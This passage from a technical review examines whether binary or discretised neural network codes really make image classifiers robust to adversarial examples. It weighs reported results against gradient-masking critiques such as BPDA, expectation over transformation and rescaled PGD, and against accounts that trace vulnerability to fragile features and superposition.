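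The paper measures robustness as the size of the smallest label-changing perturbation that DeepFool found, divided by the size of the input. On CIFAR-10 this ratio rose from 0.013 for the ordinary network to 0.586 with the penalty, and on CIFAR-100 from 0.007 to 0.183. The gains in the results table range from about 26 to 56 times, which is large but less than the two orders of magnitude claimed in the text.

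Accuracy on unmodified images also rose, from 94.50% to 94.98% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.22% to 77.96% on CIFAR-100, which is more relevant to overfitting than to attacks. The results for each network come from whichever of four learning rates did best on the test set, so the accuracies are probably slightly too high.

### Binarity or compression

In the intermediate revision, Sbailò and Ghiringhelli ran DeepFool on 100 test images per experiment and added a third dataset, SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. The narrow layers had 6 units for CIFAR-10, 64 for CIFAR-100 and 4 for SVHN, and the wide layer always had 512. The table gives the average relative change needed to alter the label.

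| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet | 0.014 | 0.007 | 0.028 |
| With a narrow linear layer | 0.014 | 0.007 | 0.030 |
| With a narrow nonlinear layer | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.035 |
| With a narrow linear layer and the penalty | 0.470 | 0.218 | 0.564 |
| With a wide linear layer and the penalty | 0.392 | 0.143 | 0.118 |

The extra layer does almost nothing without the penalty, so the improvement in DeepFool scores comes from the penalty. Narrow layers seem to help too. The gap between narrow and wide layers is nearly fivefold on SVHN, although on CIFAR-10 it is within the variation between runs. Sbailò and Ghiringhelli note that the wide and narrow versions had similar spread within classes, so tight clusters alone can't account for the scores.

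This comparison can't separate the effect of binarity from that of compression, because both penalised networks were compressed and close to binary. In the latest version, narrower layers also had more sharply separated values, so comparing widths doesn't separate the two effects either.

If the last-layer code *z* of a trained network is rotated so that its coordinates are no longer two-valued, and the final weights are rotated to match, the network gives exactly the same class scores for every possible image, including adversarial ones. It is therefore exactly as robust as before, so two-valued coordinates do not add robustness by themselves. Any benefit has to come from how tightly the classes cluster, how the clusters are arranged, or what the penalty does to the earlier layers. This makes the method weak evidence for discrete codes in general, even if the robustness is genuine. The argument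 does not apply to a binarized neural network, because the next layer receives only the rounded values, and rotating the pre-activations before rounding would change what the network computes.

### Does a small output mean a stable one?

Sbailò and Ghiringhelli argue that collapse makes the network robust by enforcing Lipschitz continuity. A function has Lipschitz constant *L* if moving its input by some distance never moves its output by more than *L* times that distance. If *z* lies a distance *m* from the nearest point where the predicted class changes, no change to the image smaller than *m*/*L* can alter the prediction, so a smaller *L* would protect against larger changes.

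But confining *z* to a small region doesn't limit *L*. A function that stays between -0.01 and +0.01 can still go from one end of that range to the other over an arbitrarily short distance, so its slope can be arbitrarily steep.

Even if *L* shrinks along with the output, the margin *m* shrinks too, so a smaller *L* doesn't by itself make the network harder to fool. For example, if two classes sit at +1 and -1, the boundary is at zero and *L* is 10, the guarantee covers input changes of up to 0.1. Dividing the layer's output by 100 moves the classes to +0.01 and -0.01 and reduces *L* to 0.1, so the guarantee still covers changes of up to 0.1.

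In these networks, shrinking the representation can't move a decision boundary. Sbailò and Ghiringhelli removed the constant terms from the final layer, so multiplying *z* by any positive number rescales all the class scores equally and leaves the predicted class of every image unchanged. For the Lipschitz argument to work, the penalty would have to reduce *L* by a larger factor than it reduces the margin *m*. That could happen, but showing it would require separate evidence, such as measured values of *m*/*L*.

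Collapse may also make the network's slopes more uneven. A network that maps nearly all cat images to one point and nearly all dog images to another is flat around each group and has to cross from one point to the other somewhere in between. The network is robust if the flat regions are wide, but the collapse argument covers only the training images, so the steep part could start very close to them.

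### Neural collapse under attack

Papyan and colleagues suggested that neural collapse helps against adversarial examples. Su and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with two kinds of convolutional network, training both for 400 epochs so that collapse could develop. They applied PGD with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 to the training images, where collapse is strongest.

Random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 per pixel value barely disturbed the clusters, but PGD destroyed them and cut accuracy to 0%. The attacked images' vectors moved close in angle to the mean of a wrong class, which Su and colleagues call cluster leaping. When they targeted the attack to make the network classify images from each class as the next class in the list, it succeeded every time. A compact, well-separated code can therefore represent an attacked image as a clear example of the wrong class.

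The attack affected earlier layers less, even though classes are less compact there. A simple classifier that Su and colleagues built from the class means in those layers still labelled about 40% of the attacked images correctly. The attack targeted the full network, so one aimed directly at this classifier might well lower that figure. Even so, the result doesn't suggest that tighter clusters give more protection.

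Networks can also be robust without collapse. Adversarial training produced collapse on both unmodified and attacked training images, with the same class means for both. But TRADES, another training method that produces robust networks, left each class about ten times more spread out by the same measure.

The results remove one reason to expect Sbailò and Ghiringhelli's method to work, but they don't refute it, because these networks lacked its penalty and their classes were much less compressed. Su and colleagues also confirmed that neural collapse doesn't carry over to test images in ordinary networks. The stricter collapse produced by the penalty may not fully carry over either. In the intermediate revision, Sbailò and Ghiringhelli used distance from the class means to tell correct predictions on test images from mistakes, and this worked better with the penalty than without it. Those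 distances couldn't have separated the two if every test image had landed exactly on a class point.

### Whether the DeepFool distances are believable

The case for robustness therefore rests on the DeepFool numbers. DeepFool treats the network as linear near the current image. For each rival class, it estimates the distance to the boundary by dividing the gap between that class's score and the original class's score by the slope of the gap. This estimate would be exact if the network were linear. DeepFool then steps towards the nearest estimated boundary and repeats until the label changes. The change it finds is only an upper limit on the smallest adversarial change.

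DeepFool's estimate of the distance to the boundary can be badly wrong where the network is nearly flat. Suppose the gap between two scores is tanh(*x*), which levels off at +1 and -1, and the image is at *x* = 0.5. The boundary is at zero, so the true distance is 0.5, and DeepFool's first estimate is 0.59, which is reasonable. If the curve is ten times steeper, so that the gap is tanh(10*x*), the boundary stays at zero, but the curve is almost level at 0.5 and the estimate becomes about 550. A step of that size flips the label, so DeepFool stops there and returns a change more than a thousand times too large. The penalty pushes networks towards nearly constant scores within a class, which is this kind of shape, but Sbailò and Ghiringhelli's results don't establish how flat their networks are around test images.

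Converting the relative distances into ordinary L2 distances gives another reason for doubt. The usual L2 perturbation budget on CIFAR-10 is 128/255, or about 0.5. Sbailò and Ghiringhelli don't state how they scaled the pixel values before measuring, so the conversion must assume one of two likely scalings.

If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, a typical CIFAR-10 image has an L2 length of about 30, so a relative change of 0.586 is a distance of about 17, or 35 times the usual perturbation budget. That is almost certainly larger than the smallest change that would alter the label, because a typical image is only about 14 away from a blank rectangle in the dataset's average colour. The network must assign the rectangle to some class, so any image it puts in a different class changes label if it is turned into the rectangle.

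If they first standardised the pixels, as is common, by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, the same figure corresponds to a distance of about 8 on the original scale, or 16 times the budget. This is at least possible. An attacker would typically have had to change an image as much as removing 59% of its contrast would. Under either scaling, the ordinary network's figure of 0.013 comes to between 0.2 and 0.4, which is unremarkable.

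A similar defence has failed before. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, trained networks to give similar class scores to pairs of images and reported that accuracy under PGD on ImageNet rose from 1.5% to 27.9%. They also proposed logit squeezing, which penalises large class scores, much as latent point collapse penalises large values one layer earlier. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) retested these methods and found that logit squeezing, and logit pairing without adversarial examples, made gradient-based attacks harder without making the networks robust. Pairing with adversarial examples was not drastically better than adversarial training alone. PGD found the adversarial examples it had missed when it was run with thoroughly tuned settings and many random restarts.

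AutoAttack would be a much better test than DeepFool. *Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE* (2024) explains that one of its PGD versions uses an error measure that doesn't change when all the class scores are rescaled, so very small scores wouldn't weaken it. AutoAttack also has a component that doesn't use gradients, so flat regions wouldn't interfere with it as they can with DeepFool. There seems to be no published AutoAttack result for latent point collapse. Results for other networks trained without adversarial examples are discouraging. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that AutoAttack cut the accuracy of nearly all models not built for robustness to below 10%.

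## The case that the robustness is a failure of the attacks

DeepFool's trouble with flat regions is a form of gradient masking, which discrete codes can cause for any attack that follows a gradient. Sceptics think masking explains most of the reported robustness of discrete networks, and such suspicions have often been right. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a major machine-learning conference that year. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly.

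### Three ways to lose a gradient

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, either because the network contains a step with no useful derivative or because its arithmetic is numerically unstable. A sign unit shatters the gradient by design. Athalye and colleagues get round this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the network forwards unchanged, but replaces the rounding step with a similar smooth function when computing the gradient. The straight-through estimator is the special case in which the smooth function is the identity. The gradients BPDA produces are slightly inaccurate, so the attack needs more iterations, but it still reaches an adversarial example.

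Anyone who trains a BNN already has such a substitute gradient, but it may not be the best one for an attack. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that reusing the training substitute can make attacks ineffective, so it tries several substitutes on each image.

Networks that draw random numbers at test time, such as those that round at random, have stochastic gradients. The best direction in which to perturb the input for one draw may be a poor one for the next, so a gradient computed from a single draw can mislead an attacker. The attacker can correct for this by averaging the gradient over many draws before each step, a method called expectation over transformation.

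Gradients can shrink to almost nothing (vanish) or grow out of control (explode) as they are propagated back to the image. Athalye and colleagues found this problem in defences that feed a network's output back into it many times. In binary networks the usual cause is large class scores, as in the plain binary networks of Galloway and colleagues.

### Warning signs

More steps, more knowledge or a bigger budget should never leave an attacker worse off. Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masking, most of which break this rule:

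- A single-step attack does more damage than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still leaves some accuracy.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A much larger budget does not make the attack much more successful.

Some of the results above for discrete networks fit this list. FGSM was more effective than PGD against the 2-bit network of Rakin and colleagues, and a transferred attack worked better than a direct one against the plain binary network of Galloway and colleagues.

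A defence can pass all five checks and still be masking its gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had come to treat the list as a sufficient test, which it isn't, particularly for defences that add random noise. Plotting the error around an image can help reveal masking. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) did this for a recent defence and found so many spikes and local minima that plain gradient search was unlikely to succeed.

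### Thermometer encoding

Buckman and colleagues designed thermometer encoding to break the linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. The encoding turns each pixel into a row of ones and zeros, and each digit has its own weight in the first layer. The network can therefore learn almost any staircase-shaped response to brightness, whereas an ordinary first layer can only respond linearly. Even with 256 levels, which lose no information from an 8-bit image, the encoding would change how the network can respond, so it does more than reduce colour depth.

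Ordinary gradients can't pass through the code, so they also had to build their own white-box attack. It replaces each pixel's code with a weighted mixture of all the codes within the budget and follows the gradient with respect to the weights. The mixture sharpens during the attack, and at the end each pixel takes the code with the largest weight.

Buckman and colleagues tested thermometer-encoded networks on CIFAR-10 against seven-step attacks with perturbations of up to 0.031 (about 8/255). Without adversarial training, a thermometer-encoded network kept 50.5% accuracy, compared with 1.7% for an ordinary network. Adversarial training raised this to 79.2%, while the best earlier result was 50.0%. Accuracy on unmodified images was 89.9%, slightly higher than the earlier adversarially trained network's 87.3%.

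Their own tables contained warning signs. Without adversarial training, accuracy was higher under the iterative attack (50.5%) than under single-step FGSM (48.5%). They also varied the number of levels in the adversarially trained networks. In the table below, the transferred attack uses images from an ordinary adversarially trained network.

| Levels | White-box attack | Transferred attack |
|---|---|---|
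| 4 | 61.9% | 73.0% |
| 8 | 67.2% | 71.1% |
| 16 | 79.2% | 68.0% |
| 32 | 72.9% | 59.3% |
| 64 | 69.4% | 51.8% |

Accuracy under the transferred attack falls steadily as the levels get finer, as one would expect if wide levels absorb small changes. Accuracy under the white-box attack peaks at 16 levels, and from there on the attacker who knows the network does worse than the one who doesn't. The headline figure of 79.2% comes from this suspicious range.

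Athalye and colleagues attacked the same defence with BPDA. They kept the real code in the forward pass and computed the gradient by replacing each hard step with a ramp that is flat below the threshold and rises steadily above it. The attack was many times less effective when it used the ramp in both the forward and backward passes, so it mattered that the attack used the network's true outputs.

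Without adversarial training, accuracy fell from 50% to 0%, and to 1% at half the perturbation budget. With adversarial training, they reproduced the 80% result using the original attack, then cut it to 30% with their own. Ordinary adversarial training without the encoding kept 47% in the same study, so adding the encoding made the network considerably less robust. They attributed this to training on examples from a weak attack, which left the network unprepared for a stronger one.

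Thermometer encoding discretises only the input, not the hidden layers, so its failure doesn't directly refute the claim about binary activations. But it had the same motive as binary activations and posed the same obstacle to measuring robustness. Athalye and colleagues also circumvented bit-depth reduction, the kind of pixel rounding behind Panda and colleagues' best scores, by treating the rounding as the identity function in the backward pass.

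### Winner-take-all units and output codes

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, deliberately damaged the gradient. Their activation function keeps the *k* largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. This code is only partly discrete, because the kept values are still continuous, but the choice of which values to keep is discrete and can change abruptly when the image changes slightly. They reported better robustness than ordinary networks in every white-box comparison.

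Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, retested this method along with twelve other defences and circumvented all thirteen. They found that the network's output around a given image stayed roughly constant and then jumped, even for changes below 0.1% of the input. The gradient therefore described only a tiny region around the image, so they averaged it over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image at each step. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 fell from the reported 13.1% to 0%. For the adversarially trained version it fell from 50.0% to 0.16%, so here too the defence had removed the benefit of adversarial training.

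Xiao and colleagues had checked their results with transferred attacks, which are built against a substitute model, but the success of these attacks depends on how closely the substitute resembles the target. According to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best transferred attacks typically succeed less than half the time, which is too weak to disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy.

Error-correcting output codes make the network's output discrete. Each class gets a codeword of ones and zeros, and a separate classifier learns to predict each digit. The system then chooses the class whose codeword is nearest to the predictions. If the codewords differ in many places, an attacker should have to fool many classifiers at once. Verma and Swami reported 57% accuracy for such a system on CIFAR-10 under attacks limited to perturbations of 0.031.

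Verma and Swami had also reported nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, which can't be right. With that budget, an attacker can turn every pixel of every image to mid-grey. All the images are then identical, so the classifier must give them all the same label and can be right for only one in ten. Verma and Swami had taken the curve that includes this figure as evidence against masking, because accuracy fell quickly as the budget grew.

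The cause was numerically unstable gradients, which arose because the code squeezed each prediction into the range from 0 to 1, took a logarithm, converted the results into probabilities and then took another logarithm. Tramèr and colleagues removed the unnecessary steps and used a different error measure, and accuracy dropped below 20%. When they aimed the attack at each of the nine wrong classes in turn, with five random starts per class, accuracy fell below 5%.

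*Beware the Black-Box* (2020), an independent retest using black-box attacks, also supports this case on CIFAR-10. Winner-take-all networks did about as well as undefended ones or slightly worse in almost all cases, and output codes did worse against all but the weakest attacker. On FashionMNIST, though, output codes improved accuracy by an average of 6.8 points.

### Binarised networks under PGD

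The most direct evidence about binary networks comes from *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (Gupta and Ajanthan, 2022), which compared full-precision networks with networks that had binary weights, or binary weights and activations, in every layer. Under a 20-step PGD attack on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, the accuracy of full-precision networks fell to about zero, while a VGG-16 (a standard convolutional network) with binary weights and activations kept 78% accuracy. Its accuracy was still 59% when the attack tried 20 random starting points for each image.

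Gupta and Ajanthan then checked a binary ResNet-18 for gradient masking. Adding more steps didn't make the PGD attack stronger, and adversarial images transferred from a full-precision network did more damage than PGD on the binary network itself, both signs of masking. A larger perturbation budget did increase the damage, as it would without masking, but they attribute this to PGD's random starting perturbation, which grows with the budget.

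Their explanation starts from how an attack computes its gradient. Let *a* be the vector of class scores. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, *p_i* = exp(*a_i*)/Σ exp(*a_j*), and the cross-entropy error *ℓ* compares these with *y*, a vector that has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the image *x* is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x} = (p - y)^{T} J$$

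The first factor, *p* − *y*, is the error signal. The second, *J*, is the Jacobian, a table of how much each class score changes with each pixel value. In a network with binary activations, the attacker has to use a substitute gradient to compute *J*. If the softmax gives the correct class a probability of 1, then *p* equals *y*, so the error signal and the whole gradient are zero whatever *J* contains.

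Suppose the correct one of ten classes scores 110 points more than each of the others. Each of those then has a probability of roughly 10⁻⁴⁸, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. A gap that big is quite possible in a binary final layer, because a sum of 512 products, each +1 or -1, can lie anywhere from -512 to 512.

The remedy is to multiply all the class scores by a positive number β before the softmax. This doesn't change their order, so every image keeps its predicted class, and any adversarial example for the rescaled network also fools the original. With β = 0.02, the gap of 110 becomes 2.2. The correct class now has a probability of about 0.50 and each other class about 0.055, so the error signal is no longer zero.

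The gradient of the rescaled error is β(*p*(β) − *y*)ᵀ*J*, so β can also be too small. As β approaches zero, the error signal *p*(β) − *y* gets larger, but the factor β shrinks the gradient to zero. Gupta and Ajanthan tried two rules for choosing β. The first sets β from the average singular value of *J*, a measure of how strongly the network stretches changes to its input, and keeps the correct class's probability at least 0.01 below 1. The second picks, for each image, the β that makes the gradient most sensitive to small changes in the image. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy, with the first rule in the last column.

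| Network | Unmodified images | PGD | PGD, 20 starts | Rescaled PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, full-precision | 94.5% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, binary weights | 93.2% | 26.98% | 17.91% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, binary weights and activations | 87.7% | 8.57% | 1.94% | 0.03% |
| VGG-16, full-precision | 93.3% | 0.04% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16, binary weights | 91.5% | 47.32% | 38.49% | 0.00% |
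| VGG-16, binary weights and activations | 89.7% | 78.01% | 59.26% | 0.01% |

The VGG-16's 78% accuracy under attack disappears after a change that does not alter any of its predictions. A different attack confirms this. The version of PGD in AutoAttack whose loss does not depend on the scale of the scores reduced the same network's accuracy to 0.38%.

Saturation may not fully explain why the attacks fail. PGD in the L-infinity norm uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a tiny gradient doesn't weaken the attack unless the arithmetic rounds it to zero. In the ResNet-18 with binary weights, the measurements imply that at least a fifth of the entries were zero before rescaling. But in the version that also had binary activations, hardly any entries were zero, and the average error signal was no smaller than in the full-precision network. Rescaling may help there by changing the gradient's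 direction. With a large β, the gradient mostly reflects the closest rival class, and reducing β gives the other classes more weight.

This gap in the explanation doesn't weaken the result. The rescaled attack found misclassified images within the perturbation budget, and those images exist regardless of why plain PGD missed them.

Saturation also occurs in ordinary networks. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports that ordinary networks trained to classify marks on ballot papers had zero gradients because they were often completely confident. Some binary networks, however, don't mask their gradients. Gupta and Ajanthan found no masking on ImageNet, where binary networks usually keep their first and last layers in full precision and use scaling factors in between. Plain FGSM and PGD succeeded completely against these networks.

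Attacks that use no gradients avoid gradient masking but can be weak for other reasons. Square Attack, which changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help the attack, left the binary ResNet-18 with 21.5% accuracy and the full-precision one with 0.6%. Rescaled PGD reduced both to practically zero, so the Square Attack result alone is not good evidence that the binary network is more robust.

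### Random rounding in spiking networks

Spiking networks process an image over several time steps, and their hidden units output only 0 or 1 at each step. *Controllable Stochastic Quantization Encoding for Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of feeding images into these networks. With exact pixel values as input and no adversarial training, a spiking VGG-11 classified 90.9% of unmodified CIFAR-10 images correctly but 0% under a PGD attack at 8/255, so its binary hidden activations did not protect it from this attack.

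With a scale of *N*, their method randomly rounds each pixel value to one of the two nearest multiples of 1/*N*, with probabilities that keep the average equal to the original value. If *N* is 2, a pixel of 0.6 becomes 1 with probability 0.2 and 0.5 with probability 0.8. The network draws new values at each of eight time steps. Setting *N* to 1 gives Poisson encoding, an older method in which each pixel is either 0 or 1. The adaptive version of PGD in the table adjusts its own step size.

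| Pixel encoding | Unmodified images | PGD, 50 steps | Adaptive PGD, 10 steps | Transferred PGD, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact values | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.4% |
| Random, *N* = 2 | 87.4% | 6.4% | 16.8% | 62.7% |
| Random, *N* = 1 | 81.7% | 14.7% | 29.1% | 62.9% |

Raising *N* from 2 to 8 cut accuracy under every attack to nearly zero. The *N* = 8 encoding is still discrete, with only nine possible values per pixel, so discreteness can't explain the coarser versions' higher accuracy. The coarser versions differ in having larger random jumps. At *N* = 2, rounding can move a pixel by almost 0.5, about 16 times the attacker's budget.

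Even the remaining 6.4% may not be real if the attack handled the randomness poorly. Liu and colleagues tried several substitute gradients and two ways of computing them, and reported the strongest attack. Their straight-through gradient also adds up the eight time steps, each with its own random rounding, which averages out some of the noise. But they don't describe averaging over repeated encodings of the same image, which is the standard attack on a randomised defence.

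The noise may have interfered with the attacks. At *N* = 2, with ten steps each, accuracy was 16.8% under the adaptive attack and 9.4% under plain PGD, although the adaptive attack is normally stronger. It adjusts its step size according to whether the error has risen, which is hard to judge when the encodings are random. However, white-box attacks did far more damage than transferred ones, as they normally do.

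Attacks on earlier randomised defences give reason to expect lower figures. Athalye and colleagues attacked a defence that switches off hidden units at random. They averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each step, and accuracy fell to 0% at a perturbation size of 0.031. The same kind of averaging reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0% for a defence that resizes and pads images at random. Tramèr and colleagues point out that even averaging may not be enough if the attack optimises the wrong quantity.

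### What a failed measurement leaves open

These results show that the claimed advantage of discrete networks was unproven, but they don't show that discrete networks are less robust than ordinary ones. Gupta and Ajanthan's rescaled attack reduces the accuracy of both kinds of network to about zero at a perturbation budget of 8/255, so that test can't rank them. A smaller budget might still separate them. Tramèr and colleagues also say that some versions of the techniques they broke may improve robustness.

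*Securing LLMs in the Wild*, a 2026 paper on language models that run on local devices, repeats the warning about false security from rounding, but adds that transferred attacks are often more successful against quantised networks than against full-precision ones. This can't be a general rule for discretisation, because Liu and colleagues' transferred attacks on CIFAR-10 did less damage to networks with coarse random inputs.

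Masking and real robustness can also occur together. *Keep It Real* (2025) studied defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. For one compression model, the attack worked about as well with random noise in place of the gradient, so the real gradient was useless to the attack and the apparent robustness came from masking. Other models gained robustness when their reconstructions were more realistic, without any increase in masking.

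Two other results give some support to the view that the robustness is real. *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (2023) reports that output codes resist tailored attacks better when the classifiers are independent and the codewords are well separated. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) reports that one type of spiking network with no added defence did about as well as several published defences. It attributes this to gradients with few non-zero entries, and includes a check of gradient size to rule out gradient masking. The check helps but isn't decisive, because a gradient describes only the effect of very small input changes, and a spiking unit's output can jump when the change is slightly larger. Another type of spiking network in the same study lacked this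 robustness, so binary outputs alone don't explain it.

Masking does make a network worse in one situation, when it weakens the attack used for adversarial training. This happened with thermometer encoding and seems to have happened with winner-take-all units. It doesn't seem to explain the poor results of adversarial training on BNNs, since Gupta and Ajanthan found that training with their rescaled attack worked about as well as training with plain PGD. They think this is because networks start training with random weights that give usable gradients. In their adversarially trained ResNet-18s, accuracy under the strongest attacks was 47.2% at full precision and 40.7% with binary weights, using the same binarisation method as in the table above. They didn't report a version with binary activations.

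## Whether continuity is what makes networks vulnerable

Gradient masking explains much of the robustness measured so far, but rounding could still be the right kind of remedy if adversarial examples exist because networks are continuous. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to a narrower property, the nearly linear way networks respond to their inputs. Two rival explanations are fragile patterns in the training data and the crowding of many features into few units.

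Continuity by itself can't be the cause. Every classifier ends with a discrete step, picking one class, so it has boundaries where a tiny change to the input alters the label. A classifier is vulnerable if ordinary images lie close to those boundaries, which can happen with or without jumps in the hidden layers. Galloway and colleagues point out that attackers had already used substitute networks to fool decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers, whose outputs change only in jumps.

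Near-linearity is a better candidate than continuity for what makes networks vulnerable. If small changes build up because each layer passes them on in proportion, a network that rounds at every layer should be more robust than a full-precision one of similar accuracy, even without adversarial training. There is no sign of this on CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, where Gupta and Ajanthan's rescaled attack left networks with binary weights and activations at most 0.03% accurate. The hypothesis could still hold if the vulnerability comes from the weighted sums, which stay linear in a binary network, but then binary activations wouldn't remove the cause.

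### Predictive but fragile features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) trace this vulnerability to the data. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it stays correlated under the worst allowed perturbation. Standard training optimizes only for accuracy, so a network will use useful features whether or not they are robust.

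In their main experiment, they chose a target class for each training image, altered the image slightly so that an ordinary network put it in that class, and relabelled it as that class. To a person, the new labels look wrong. They then trained new networks on these images and tested them on unmodified CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy was 63.3% when they chose the targets at random and 43.7% when every image of a class got the same wrong label, compared with 95.3% after training on the original data.

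The 43.7% result is more informative. In that version, the visible content of each image matches the wrong class, so a network that relied on it would misclassify almost every test image. The perturbations must have carried real information about the classes. This kind of vulnerability is therefore not overfitting, because the fragile features help classify new images.

Ilyas and colleagues analyse a simple case in which each class forms a bell-shaped cloud of points. A similar example shows why rounding might not help. Suppose each input consists of two independent numbers. The first averages +1 in one class and -1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.1 and -0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05, so it separates the classes better but is much easier to tamper with. The table gives the accuracy of three classifiers before and after an attacker moves each number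 by up to 0.2.

| Classifier | Unmodified inputs | Attacked inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Best weighted sum of both numbers | 98.7% | 8% |
| Best rule using only the two signs | 97.7% | 2% |
| First number alone | 84.1% | 79% |

The rule that uses signs is a discrete code, and it fails as badly as the weighted sum because both rely on the second number. Ignoring that number gives real protection but lowers accuracy by about 14 points. On this account, a discrete network trained in the ordinary way should stay vulnerable. Adversarial examples made for full-precision networks should also work on it, since both kinds of network learn from the same data. Gupta and Ajanthan's binary ResNet-18 fits the second prediction, because images made for a full-precision network damaged its accuracy more than plain PGD did.

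Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that fragile features are the only cause, and note that one can construct adversarial examples that don't exploit them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question how useful these features are. They built CIFAR-10 training sets containing only robust or only fragile features, and trained networks on them with labels and with three methods that need no labels. They then measured the accuracy of a simple classifier on top of each network, relative to one trained on the original images. In the worst case, robust features kept 79% of the original accuracy and fragile ones kept 31%.

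They conclude that fragile features are more like shortcuts tied to one training method. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between training methods. A codebook learned by reconstructing images might therefore avoid some of the fragile features a classifier would learn, but that wouldn't make it robust. Networks trained without labels on the robust features alone still did badly under AutoAttack, which suggests that the data is not the only source of the problem.

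### Features that share dimensions

The other rival account starts from how networks store features. A layer can represent more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap. Interpretability researchers call this superposition. If feature *i* has strength *a_i* and direction *v_i* (with length 1), reading off feature *j* gives

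$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

where *h* is the vector of activations and the sum is interference from the other features. Suppose fifty features each overlap with feature *j* by 0.1. An ordinary image might contain two of them at full strength, which adds only 0.2 to the reading. An attacker who raises all fifty by 0.2 adds 1.0, as much as if feature *j* itself were fully present.

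*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a small artificial task. Each input lists evidence for *k* classes, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. The network has two linear layers with *m* units between them. When *m* was smaller than *k*, PGD found adversarial examples that followed the directions predicted from the overlaps, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. When *m* equalled *k*, the classes no longer had to share directions, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example at any perturbation size tested.

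This network is continuous and exactly linear, so neither property is enough to make a network vulnerable. However, the task is unusually easy for it because the correct answer depends on simple sums of the inputs, and no such formula exists for photographs.

The overlaps also explain why attacks transfer between networks. Correlations in the training data limit how a network can arrange its features. With uncorrelated inputs, networks trained from different random starts arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks on one worked on another. With strong correlations, the arrangements were nearly identical, and 98% of attacks transferred.

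Stevinson and colleagues tested real images by putting a narrow layer before the final layer of vision transformers. They used the final layer's weights to predict how an attack from one class to another would change the scores of the remaining classes. On CIFAR-10, the predicted and measured changes had a correlation of 0.89 when the narrow layer had two units and 0.16 when it had ten. The correlations were calculated over successful attacks, so the ten-unit version was still vulnerable, but overlap between the class directions explains little about the attacks on it. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but have not shown that it is necessary.

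Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, might be the main cause of adversarial vulnerability. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. When the features were rarer, the networks represented more of them and were generally more vulnerable. Adversarial training made the networks more robust and led them to represent fewer features.

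Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition directly in a full-sized network, so their evidence for such networks is indirect. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of ResNet-18 ImageNet classifiers, to reconstruct each layer's activations from a few entries in a large learned set of features. The autoencoders were more accurate on adversarially trained networks, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. The result would also fit the account of Ilyas and colleagues, because a network that no longer uses fragile features has fewer features to represent.

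According to the superposition account, rounding helps only if it reduces crowding among features. A binary unit carries at most one bit, so binarising a layer without widening it may well make crowding worse. A threshold filters out weak interference, but Gorton and Lewis note that ordinary networks already learn negative offsets that do this, and an attacker can combine enough small contributions to overcome the offsets.

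Width should therefore matter more for binary networks. It did in the PGD-trained networks of Galloway and colleagues, where the scaled binary version did worse than the full-precision one with 64 filters and slightly better with 256. But extra width could also help a binary network for other reasons. Sbailò and Ghiringhelli's results suggest the opposite, since narrower layers gave larger DeepFool distances, though those distances are doubtful.

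### A binary code inside ordinary networks

Göring and colleagues ran experiments with random activation sizes, which suggested that ordinary image classifiers rely mainly on the signs of their activations, even without binarisation. The group defines a network's sign code as the signs of all its hidden activations. A ReLU output of zero counts as negative, so for ReLU networks the code records which units are on.

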